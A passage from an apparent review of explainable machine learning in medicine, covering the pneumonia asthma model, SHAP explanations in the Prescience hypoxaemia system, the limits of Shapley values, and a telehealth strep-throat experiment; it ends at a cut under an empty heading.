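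The weight also depends on what else is in the model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) discusses adding a feature highly correlated with asthma and retraining. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk. Intensive care would be an obvious feature to add. In the example, asthma's weight would change to +0.70 and intensive care would get a large negative weight. This works only if some patients with asthma stayed out of intensive care. If all of them went there and nobody else did, the two features would be identical, and no method could separate their effects.

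Experts noticed the asthma rule because its weight had the wrong sign. They would have had much more trouble spotting a weight that was only too small. If intensive care had reduced deaths among asthmatic patients only to 13%, the weight would have been +0.19. A doctor, expecting asthma to raise the risk, would probably see nothing wrong with that weight, even though it badly understates the danger of sending these patients home.

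Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves as causal, though they speculate about causes themselves. The curve for age jumps at 67, and they wonder whether retirement affects people's activity, insurance or willingness to seek care early. It jumps again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently or because of a quirk in the model. They offer these explanations as guesses, and the curve doesn't show which is right.

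Other curves reflect how hospitals keep records. The model predicts lower risk for patients with no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The database recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, so 91% of patients have a recorded rate of zero and none has one between 40 and 120. The heart rate curve still has a value at 80 beats per minute, although there is no patient data at that rate. Caruana and colleagues discovered this because the graph looked odd, which suggests that graphing a model's curves can help expose problems in its data.

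### Finding and repairing the other patterns

The readable model also showed that the team was right to worry about hidden patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients receive earlier or more aggressive care. Experts can notice such problems in a readable model, but they can also miss them. Researchers on the 1990s project hadn't recognized either pattern, although their rules and logistic regression were readable too.

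Once they have noticed one, they can set the curve to zero or redraw it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents software for editing additive models, sets the asthma effect to zero and calls this edit conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. In the invented example, a weight of zero would still be 0.70 too low. Redrawing the curve could correct this, but someone would have to get the right number from outside the data.

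Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could be worse than either. The model also uses wheezing and chronic lung disease as features, and these could pick up part of the asthma pattern. The misleading effect would then remain, but no curve labelled "asthma" would show it.

*GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper on the same software, describes a hypothetical scenario in which doctors and data scientists examine the pneumonia model together. They see the predicted probability of death rise by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, then fall for patients over 100. The same age pattern exists in a random forest and in boosted trees trained on the data, but it is harder to detect there. The scenario shows that the edits are easy to make, but not whether real doctors would make good ones.

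Collecting better data addresses the cause of the problem. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used records of 2,287 patients, including people treated outside hospital. They predicted death as well as severe complications and emergencies such as intensive-care admission for respiratory failure. A patient whom intensive care saves from respiratory failure therefore counts as a dire outcome, so effective treatment is less likely to make a severe case look mild. The researchers chose this definition for a more general reason, that admission decisions depend on more than the risk of death.

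### Lists for individual patients

Caruana and colleagues also used their method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. This model has 4,456 terms, too many to read through, so they show the six terms that raised the predicted risk most for each of three patients. These lists are feature-weight explanations in which each term's contribution is exact.

One of these patients had a 93% predicted chance of returning, compared with an average of about 9%. That is a rise of about 5 on the log-odds scale. The six terms on the list add up to about 1.5, so more than two-thirds of the rise came from terms the doctor wouldn't see. Four of the six also overlap, because they count inpatient visits ever and in the last 12, six and three months. The list reports the model's terms exactly, but a doctor would learn little from it except that the patient has often been in hospital.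 Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms can't fully explain a prediction. They didn't test whether such lists changed doctors' decisions.

### Rudin's argument and the main reply

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are readable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. Grote (2023) writes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that this argument rests on the claims that explanations of black boxes are often unfaithful to the model and that black boxes don't necessarily predict better than readable ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) even expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box.

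The pneumonia case supports Rudin's argument well. The additive model was slightly more accurate than the random forest, so a hospital would have lost no accuracy by choosing it. It was also much easier to repair. A SHAP chart of the neural network might well have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but the researchers could not have fixed the network by changing one number.

The main reply, which Grote traces to the philosopher Alex John London, is that doctors should judge a model by whether it works, even if nobody understands it. Trials have shown that some drugs help, so doctors prescribe them even though nobody fully understands how they work. London would hold models to the same standard, preferably in randomised trials. He also argues that causal explanations of a model's output often mislead, because medical knowledge is incomplete and the models learn only associations.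 A causal reading of the asthma weight would mislead in this way.

Testing the pneumonia models on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma problem. The patients with asthma had received the same intensive care, so the rule would have made the predictions more accurate. A randomised trial in which doctors used the model to decide on admission might have exposed the problem, but only by sending some patients with asthma home. If there were few of them, their deaths might not have stood out in the overall result. It seems far better to read the weights before running the trial, which is still needed because the weights can't show how patients would do at home.

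Grote also objects to London that drug trial results often carry over to other hospitals, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the patients or equipment differ. He concludes, with reservations, that readable models are the most promising approach. He cites research in which people struggled to find glitches even in quite simple models because there was too much information to take in. He also doubts that regression models or decision trees can match deep neural networks at reading medical images, and prefers hybrids that build readable parts into a network. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for data like the pneumonia records, where the inputs are a few dozen named features that a doctor already understands.

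## Low oxygen during surgery: SHAP explanations for anaesthetists

During an operation, a monitor shows the anaesthetist the patient's blood oxygen level, but it shows a fall only after it has begun. Prescience, a system from the University of Washington, predicts hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) and displays the features behind each prediction. Its model sums the outputs of more than a thousand decision trees, so nobody can read a feature's contribution from a curve, as they could with the additive pneumonia model. The researchers instead estimated the contributions with Shapley values.

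According to a University of Washington press release (2018), the project began with meetings at which anaesthetists said a prediction wouldn't satisfy them unless they also knew the reason for it. Lipton's complaint that researchers rarely ask doctors what they want therefore doesn't apply here.

Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2018) published the system in *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*. Their 2017 preprint, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, describes the data and the experiment in detail.

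### What the anaesthetists saw

The data cover 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. Before an operation, Prescience predicts whether the patient's oxygen saturation will drop to 92% or lower at any point during it. During the operation, it predicts whether this will happen in the next five minutes. The model used during the operation has 3,905 features, but many of them summarise the same measurement over different periods, so the display groups them.

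In the preprint's example, the odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times normal. The display splits this into four factors: 0.75 for a normal pulse, 1.4 for a low tidal volume (the amount of gas in each breath), 1.9 for a high body mass index and 1.2 for everything else.

0.75 × 1.4 × 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.4

The factors multiply because the contributions add on the log-odds scale. The display includes the last factor, so it accounts for the whole prediction, unlike the six-term lists in the readmission example.

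To test Prescience, Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded operations to five practising anaesthetists, who estimated each patient's risk relative to normal. The test covered 198 cases before surgery and 523 moments during it. The researchers randomly split the anaesthetists into two groups and gave each group Prescience's help with a different half, approximately, of the cases and moments, so nobody judged the same one both with and without help. The table gives the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

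| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large and very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of cases. But the anaesthetists never saw the predicted risk without the contributing features, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the gain came from the explanation. An anaesthetist who ignored the features and copied down the predicted risk would have scored 0.83 before surgery, better than the anaesthetists did with both.

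Lundberg and colleagues also infer that when anaesthetists moved their estimate away from Prescience's, they were more likely to make it worse than better. So the explanations did not enable them to identify the model's errors reliably. Without the explanations, they might have identified errors even less reliably, or they might have left the predictions alone and scored higher. Finding out would have required a comparison group that saw the predictions without explanations.

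The cases were also unusual. Hypoxaemia followed about a third of these moments during surgery, far more often than in an ordinary operation. In the hypoxaemic cases, the patient's oxygen had stayed at 95% or above for ten minutes before it fell, so the most obvious sign gave the doctors little warning. They also worked from a screen and could not examine the patient.

The abstract estimates that Prescience could help American doctors anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year, assuming that they now anticipate 15% and would anticipate 30% with its help. The estimate doesn't include how many of those episodes they would prevent. Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live operations. *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2026) also used past records, this time of children, and added an external validation.

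### Plausible features and treatment decisions

Before using Prescience, four anaesthetists listed the factors they considered most important. Their combined ranking largely agreed with the model's, which is evidence of plausibility. However, lung disease and asthma came second and fourth on the doctors' list for predictions before surgery, but the hospital database recorded them poorly and neither was important in the model. An anaesthetist who saw no bar for asthma could easily conclude that the prediction accounted for asthma and that asthma did not raise the risk.

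About 20% of the predicted risk during surgery comes from drugs and settings the anaesthetist controls. This is part of the display's appeal, because an anaesthetist who sees a bar for low tidal volume may conclude that raising it would help. But the model learned from operations in which anaesthetists were already trying to prevent low oxygen. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that the model predicts hypoxaemia under standard care, and they hope the explanations will help doctors recognise when a prediction reflects their own actions.

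The oxygen setting shows how hard that could be. Predicted risk rises, as expected, when the patient breathes a very low concentration of oxygen, but it also rises at high concentrations. The researchers suspect confounding, presumably because anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients they are worried about. Someone who took the bar for high oxygen as advice would turn the oxygen down. The asthma weight in the pneumonia model was misleading for much the same reason, and a better method of calculating contributions would not have fixed either problem.

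### How to calculate a Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a classifier, the features are the players and the payoff is the prediction. Start with all the features absent, introduce them one at a time, and record how much each one changes the prediction when it arrives. Then do the same for every other order. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect:

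Shapley value = sum over all orders of (prediction just after the feature arrives − prediction just before) ÷ number of orders

The toy flu model has three features, which can be turned on in six different orders. Its prediction is 0.10 with all three features off and 0.70 for the patient, so the changes in every row must add up to 0.60.

| Order of arrival | Sneeze | Headache | No fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
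| Sneeze, headache, no fatigue | +0.10 | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| Sneeze, no fatigue, headache | +0.10 | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| Headache, sneeze, no fatigue | +0.50 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Headache, no fatigue, sneeze | +0.50 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| No fatigue, sneeze, headache | +0.05 | +0.60 | −0.05 |
| No fatigue, headache, sneeze | +0.50 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+0.29** | **+0.39** | **−0.08** |

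Sneezing contributes very little if it is added before headache and 0.50 if it is added after. Averaging the two contributions splits the effect of the combination between the two symptoms.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that this rule is usually justified as the only way of dividing up the full payoff that has three properties. Two features that always have the same effect get the same value. A feature that never has an effect gets zero. And if you add two models together, each feature's value in the combined model is the sum of its values in the two. The third property is convenient for a model like Prescience, which is a sum of trees, but Kumar and colleagues point out that game theorists have considered it more questionable than the other two.

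Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually has to approximate. Prescience calculates the terms that contribute most and stops when the estimate is stable enough, which takes less than five seconds.

LIME gives different numbers for the same patient and model. The last row of the next table shows how the prediction changes when you switch off one feature and leave the other two alone.

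| | Sneeze | Headache | No fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's weight | +0.36 | +0.46 | −0.09 |
| Shapley value | +0.29 | +0.39 | −0.08 |
| Prediction lost by switching off this feature | +0.50 | +0.60 | −0.10 |

All three rows are correct. LIME's 0.36 is the slope of the linear model that fits best near the patient. The Shapley value of 0.29 is sneezing's share of the 0.60 difference between this patient and one with every feature off. The paper that introduced SHAP showed that LIME's regression produces exactly the Shapley values if it weights the altered copies in a particular way.

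A doctor who suspects hay fever and wants to discount the sneeze can't rely on either number to do so. Subtracting the Shapley value from 0.70 gives 0.41, which is even further from the model's prediction without the sneeze, 0.20, than the result she got using LIME's weight.

### What the values depend on

The toy calculation compares the patient with someone who is tired, isn't sneezing and has no headache. At a headache clinic, the comparison might instead be with someone who is tired, isn't sneezing and has a headache. The model predicts 0.30 for that person, which leaves 0.40 to explain. Sneeze now gets +0.50, "no fatigue" gets −0.10, and headache, which had the longest bar before, gets zero.

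SHAP software usually compares the patient's prediction with the average over a reference population. Kumar and colleagues object that there may be no case with that average prediction, so people might never make this comparison themselves. Merrick and Taly, whose work they discuss, let the user choose the reference. This would suit an anaesthetist, who may well want to know why a patient's risk has risen in the last ten minutes. The right reference would then be the same patient ten minutes ago.

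The next difficulty is defining "absent." A symptom can be recorded as absent, but every patient has a weight and a blood pressure, and most models can't run without them. The software therefore fills in the missing values and averages the predictions. Kumar and colleagues describe two ways of doing this.

The interventional approach takes the missing values from other patients, whether or not they fit the values already known. Prescience does this, using 20 typical cases to stand in for the whole dataset. Body mass index is calculated from height and weight, so combining one patient's index with another's height and weight can produce a person who couldn't exist. The model wasn't trained on anyone like that, so its output for them is little better than a guess, but it still enters the average. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this weakness by building models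 that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases that SHAP used. As a result, the explanations looked fair.

The conditional approach fills in only values that are consistent with what is already known about the patient. This avoids the impossible patients but requires much more modelling of how the features are related. It can also assign a contribution to a feature the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Merrick and Taly consider this paradoxical. Others think it's useful because it can reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for something like race. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a catch-22.

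Correlated features cause trouble even when the calculation is exact. Take only the tired patients in the toy model, so that sneeze and headache are the only features. The Shapley values are 0.30 for sneeze and 0.40 for headache. Now suppose that the record contains headache twice, once from the nurse and once from the doctor, and that the entries always agree. Under the conditional approach, knowing one entry is as good as knowing both, and the values become:

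| | Sneeze | Headache (nurse) | Headache (doctor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache recorded once | 0.30 | | 0.40 |
| Headache recorded twice | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Sneeze has moved to the top of the list although the predictions are the same for every patient. The two headache bars don't add up to the original 0.40. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result and suggest that it could lead two audits of the same model to different conclusions. Hospital records contain many near-duplicate features, so grouping them, as Prescience does with repeated measurements, is a sensible precaution.

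Frye and colleagues proposed a different remedy, counting only orders in which causes come before their effects. If the doctor had copied the nurse's entry, only three orders would remain. Averaged over those, the doctor's copy gets 0 and the nurse's entry gets 0.33, but sneeze stays at 0.37 and still ranks first. According to Kumar and colleagues, another drawback is that the explanation now depends heavily on how much somebody already knows about the causes.

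### What a contribution can't tell a doctor

A model that predicts hypoxaemia from tidal volume alone might give an average risk of 5% and a risk of 9% for one patient. Because tidal volume is the only feature, its Shapley value is the whole difference, +4 percentage points. The value would be the same whether a slightly larger breath raised the predicted risk, lowered it or left it unchanged. The anaesthetist can therefore see that tidal volume accounts for the raised risk, but not whether to increase or decrease the volume.

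Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem applies to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the features' contributions add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature's contribution depends only on its own curve.

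The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value and that the reference population includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. The kind of model must be flexible enough to take any shape near the patient and to bend elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do.

Under these conditions, you can pick any behaviour near the patient and any contribution, and some model will have both. The model can bend far away from the patient until the average prediction produces the contribution you picked. Someone who sees only the contribution therefore can't tell a model in which the risk rises from one in which it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues express this in terms familiar from medical tests:

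specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule for reading SHAP contributions is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, even when a contribution is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials for taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that models trained on real data may be much better behaved than the ones in the proof. So they trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used the contributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP came close to random guessing on both tasks. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images they did no better than SHAP.

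Contributions are still reliable in linear models, and for extremely small changes the model's slope at the patient's value gives the right answer. Prescience is, strictly speaking, also an exception because it uses decision trees, whose output moves in steps, but the tidal-volume example would work just as well with a tree.

Lundberg and colleagues also checked Prescience's Shapley values by replacing a feature with typical values and recording the change in the model's output. The change agreed closely with the Shapley value for exhaled carbon dioxide (R² = 0.92) and for the oxygen setting (R² = 0.81). So for these features at least, the bar roughly shows how the prediction would change if the value were typical, but not what a small adjustment would do.

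Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding that out much more simply, by changing the feature and running the model again. A screen could show the predicted risk at five different tidal volumes. The anaesthetist would then see how the model responds to changes in tidal volume, though its predictions would still reflect any confounding in the data.

### Is the Shapley value the wrong measure?

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argue that Shapley values can misrepresent a feature's importance. Both treat a feature as relevant if its value belongs to a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any value were removed. The first shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one. The second proves that irrelevant features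 can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

For example, a rule diagnoses flu only if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and half of all patients have each symptom, independently of the other. One patient has a cough but no fever. The rule can't diagnose flu without a fever, so the cough is irrelevant by the papers' definition. But the cough still gets a Shapley value of +0.125, compared with −0.375 for the absence of fever.

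A defender would say that +0.125 is sensible, because learning about the cough first does raise the chance of a flu diagnosis, which falls again only when you learn about the fever. This defence seems right to the extent that the two sides mean different things by importance. It is less convincing when the chart is meant for a doctor, because she would have to know which meaning applies. It also does little to justify giving a relevant feature a value of zero.

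Kumar and colleagues doubt that users do know. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use, and an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. They allow that Shapley values may usefully inform an investigation into a model, but they reject treating them as the answer to a specific question. That distinction seems fair.

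### When explanation methods disagree

A hospital that runs two explanation methods on the same prediction may get two different lists of top features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method per prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the numbers, since a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things. They cared whether the lists had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

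Krishna and colleagues developed measures for these concerns. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of top features that two lists share, so two top-five lists with three features in common score 0.6. LIME and SHAP agree completely about the toy flu model, but the researchers found that disagreement was common across four real datasets, six explanation methods and eight models.

They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists at technology and financial companies and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. There is little reason to expect a doctor to do better. A doctor also normally sees only one explanation, so she wouldn't know that another method disagreed.

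LIME and SHAP can disagree without either list being wrong. Comparing the flu patient with someone at a headache clinic removes headache from the SHAP chart, while LIME still puts it first, and both calculations are sound. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks, and trains models so that different methods agree about them more often. More agreement would spare developers some confusion, but it wouldn't guarantee accuracy. In the toy model, LIME and SHAP produce the same ranking, and both hide the interaction between sneezing and headache.

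Predictions from clinical notes are especially difficult to explain, because each word becomes a feature. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a language model to predict long hospital stays from the discharge summaries of 467 patients with kidney stones. They explained 20 of its predictions with LIME. Removing the top one or two words usually reduced the model's confidence sharply, but removing more than three or four made little further difference. Readers given a list of ten words may still look for meaning in all ten, though many of the listed items were "no", "and" or stray punctuation.

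Miok and colleagues also made 500 altered copies of an invented note about a patient with chest pain by masking random words. LIME calculates its weights from a model's predictions on altered copies like these. The model still gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some that were close to nonsense.

They warn that both LIME and SHAP can be unstable on such text. But their demonstrations used only LIME, and they inferred from its random sampling that its results vary between runs, without repeating the runs to measure the variation. Versions of SHAP that sample can give slightly different values each time, whereas TreeSHAP, designed for models made of decision trees, calculates its values without sampling. TreeSHAP's explanations can still mislead if the reference population is badly chosen.

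### Do more correct explanations help people?

Many people in this debate assume that more correct explanations help people understand a model better. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption with 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw wavy lines with a heatmap highlighting the part that supposedly determined an AI's decision. A peak in that part meant Class A, and a valley meant Class B. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the true explanation and could make the highlighting wrong by a chosen amount.

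They randomly assigned each participant to one of four levels of correctness, defined as the overlap between the highlighted part and the true one. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the highlighting | Average accuracy | Described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
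| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People with 70% correct highlighting did much worse than people with fully correct highlighting, so correctness clearly mattered. Reducing correctness further to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because accuracy was already close to guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show whether small improvements in an explanation method are worth having.

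The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others did no better than chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. A faithful explanation evidently isn't enough for many people, even when the rule is as simple as peak or valley.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 55% correctness, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness. Their ratings were related to their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct. A hospital that relied on satisfaction surveys might therefore not notice that its explanations were inaccurate.

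Every group saw some highlighting, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without any. Baer and colleagues also chose a task in which prior knowledge was useless. An anaesthetist knows what a low tidal volume means and may notice when a bar makes no sense, so a bad explanation might mislead her less than it did these participants. But she may also fill the gaps in a bad explanation with a plausible story of her own.

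## Strep throat: a bar chart of signs beside a familiar clinical score

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, had clinicians test a display very like the flu figure. A bar chart showed how much each of four signs in a photograph of the patient's throat counted for or against strep throat, a bacterial infection. The same clinicians also used the Modified Centor Score, a short list of findings that is already common in practice. They trusted the score slightly more than the AI with the bar chart, yet made many more correct diagnoses with the AI. Much of that gain probably comes from how the researchers set up the comparison.

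### The Centor score

Most sore throats are not strep, and it's hard to tell which ones are. Gomez and colleagues cite research in which physicians identified strep correctly only slightly more than half the time. The original Centor score, from 1981, gives one point for each of four findings. The modified version, or McIsaac score, also counts age because strep is more common in children. The table lists the modified score's items as they appear in *Diagnostic Methods, Clinical Guidelines, and Antibiotic Treatment for Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, a narrative review, and shows how two invented patients score on them.

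| Finding | Points | Child of 10 | Adult of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen tonsils or pus on the tonsils | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tender lymph nodes at the front of the neck | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No cough | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature above 38°C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 1 for 3–14, 0 for 15–44, −1 for 45 or over | 1 | −1 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **2** |

The score is a linear model with weights simple enough for a doctor to add up in her head. The list of points therefore explains the total completely and faithfully.

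The score has other advantages unrelated to explaining a prediction. Doctors know every item and look for most of them anyway, and researchers have tested the score repeatedly. Aalbers, O'Brien and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting streptococcal pharyngitis in adults in primary care*, pooled studies of the original version, and Willis, Coomar and Baragilly (2020), in *Comparison of Centor and McIsaac scores in primary care*, compared the two versions.

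The total also helps the doctor decide whether to test. According to *Use of the McIsaac Score to Predict Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, guidelines advise against testing patients who score below 3, so the child in the table would get a throat swab and the adult would not. Even with four criteria met, the chance of strep is only about 60%, so the doctor should still swab the child before prescribing antibiotics. The score is mainly useful for deciding whom not to test. The Infectious Diseases Society of America has since recommended such scores for this purpose for the first time, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *IDSA recommends use of scoring systems to guide testing*.

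The evidence for the score doesn't seem strong enough to explain why doctors accept it. The society rated the certainty of the evidence behind its recommendation as very low. *P13 Systematic review assessing the impact of using McIsaac and Centor scores* covered 14 studies from emergency and outpatient clinics, and rated the risk of bias as high in six and unclear in the other eight. Gomez and colleagues attribute clinicians' trust to familiarity and to endorsements from bodies such as the American College of Physicians. If they're right, the developer of a new AI can't earn the same trust just by displaying a similar list.

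The score is awkward to use in telehealth because it requires inspecting the tonsils and feeling the lymph nodes, and the doctor can't do either remotely. Gomez and colleagues chose this task because an AI that analyzes a smartphone photograph of the throat could help.

### The experiment

The participants were 121 American telehealth providers: 48 physicians, 60 physician assistants and 13 nurse practitioners. Each judged eight vignettes online that gave a patient's age, sex and symptoms with a photograph of the throat. The patients were real, and throat cultures had shown which ones had strep. Participants diagnosed each patient as positive or negative and then chose supportive care, antibiotics or a strep test.

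For the first four patients, two with strep and two without, participants saw the Centor rules, the patient's score and the corresponding likelihood of strep. For the other four, also evenly split, they saw "positive" or "negative" from what they believed was an AI. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of three displays with this prediction.

One group of 39 participants saw the AI's performance figures, such as sensitivity and specificity, next to those of a rapid strep test. Another 39 saw the bar chart, with bars for strawberry tongue (a red, bumpy tongue), redness, pus and enlarged tonsils. Bars above zero supported a diagnosis of strep, and bars below zero opposed it. The remaining 43 saw four earlier cases: two similar-looking ones whose diagnosis matched the AI's, and two with the opposite diagnosis.

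The study used no working AI. The researchers wrote the verdicts themselves, made them all correct, and set the bars by hand, though they note that a developer could calculate the bars with Shapley values. The experiment therefore tested how clinicians respond to a chart of this kind, not whether the chart is faithful to a model.

| | Centor score | AI with performance figures | AI with bar chart | AI with similar cases |
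|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with strep diagnosed correctly | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Patients without strep diagnosed correctly | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Patients without strep referred for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Understanding, out of 7 | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

Participants diagnosed patients with strep far more accurately with any of the three AI displays than with the Centor score. For patients without strep, only the similar cases improved accuracy significantly. Because the AI was always right, agreeing with it meant being right, so the agreement figures are the averages of the two rows above them and not a separate result.

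### Why the Centor score did so badly

Clinicians using a respected score missed nine out of ten cases of strep, probably because the likelihoods they saw were low. These were 11–17% for the patients with strep and 5–10% for those without. Gomez and colleagues counted the higher range as advice to diagnose strep. But a clinician who reads that a patient has a 15% chance of strep, and has to answer yes or no, should answer no. Someone who followed the score perfectly would have diagnosed nobody with strep and been right about two of the four patients.

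If we count both ranges as advice to answer "negative", participants agreed with the score about 83% of the time, more often than any group agreed with the AI. They answered "negative" for 90% of the patients with strep and 75% of those without. Gomez and colleagues conclude that clinicians followed the AI more while trusting it less, and they cite earlier research with similar mismatches. On this recount there is no mismatch, because clinicians followed the advice they trusted most. The researchers acknowledge that the AI gave an explicit diagnosis, whereas the Centor score gave only a low probability.

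Each participant also judged different patients with the Centor score than with the AI, and the Centor patients may have been harder to judge. The researchers deliberately included some patients whose throats looked misleading. With the Centor score, participants did worse than chance, diagnosing strep in 25% of patients who didn't have it and 10% of those who did. Participants always used the Centor score first, so practice could account for some of the later improvement.

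### What the bar chart added

None of the participants saw the AI's verdict alone, so the experiment can't show how much any of the displays contributed. The closest thing to a control group is the group that saw performance figures, which describe the AI in general and don't explain particular verdicts. Compared with that group, participants who saw the bar chart diagnosed slightly fewer patients correctly and ordered slightly more unnecessary tests, but none of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. With about 40 people in each group and only four patients per person, a modest benefit or harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

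For patients without strep, the bar chart did clearly worse than the similar cases, at 65% against 90%. Gomez and colleagues don't establish why, but it may be because a chart can include evidence for both sides. If a patient's throat was red, a bar pointing towards strep may have given some participants reason to doubt a correct negative verdict.

Participants felt they understood the bar chart fairly well. It was the only AI display they didn't rate significantly below the Centor score for understanding. Gomez and colleagues suggest this may be because both present familiar findings about the patient. But participants were rating their own understanding, and the study didn't test it. They made better decisions with the similar cases than with the bar chart, even though they rated their understanding of the similar cases a little lower.

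After adjusting for how each participant had rated the Centor score, trust fell by 0.24 points on the seven-point scale with the bar chart and by 0.41 with the performance figures. Both falls were statistically significant. Trust also fell with similar cases, but not significantly. The three AI groups didn't differ significantly from one another in trust or understanding.

Gomez and colleagues also treat unnecessary strep tests as an indirect sign of distrust. Participants referred 51% of patients without strep for a test when they saw the bar chart and 30% when they saw the Centor score. In telehealth, a test means a trip to a clinic. Some of these referrals may have followed from a wrong diagnosis, since participants with the bar chart thought 35% of these patients had strep. Wanting a test is also reasonable when an unfamiliar program has diagnosed a patient from a phone photograph. The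 three AI groups didn't differ significantly in referrals either.

A clinician deciding whether to order a test mostly needs a probability. Suppose that a patient's Centor score implies a 14% chance of strep and that an AI correctly identifies 90% of patients with strep and 90% of those without. The chance of strep after each verdict is:

after a positive verdict: (0.9 × 0.14) ÷ (0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.86) = 59%

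after a negative verdict: (0.1 × 0.14) ÷ (0.1 × 0.14 + 0.9 × 0.86) = 2%

A swab makes sense when the probability of strep is 59%, but hardly when it is 2%. The clinician can work out that probability from the Centor score and the AI's performance figures, but not from four bars for tongue, redness, pus and tonsils. The chart leaves out fever, cough and age, so she has to combine it with those findings herself. Participants never saw the Centor score and the AI together, although a real service could easily display both.

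The bar chart might have been more useful if the AI had made mistakes. Unlike an anaesthetist looking at a bar for body mass index, a clinician can check a bar for pus against the photograph, and a mismatch would be a good reason to ignore the AI's prediction. But every prediction was right, so the experiment can't measure over-reliance. Gomez and colleagues recommend testing wrong advice, as the antidepressant experiment in the next section does.

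### Marked regions and example images

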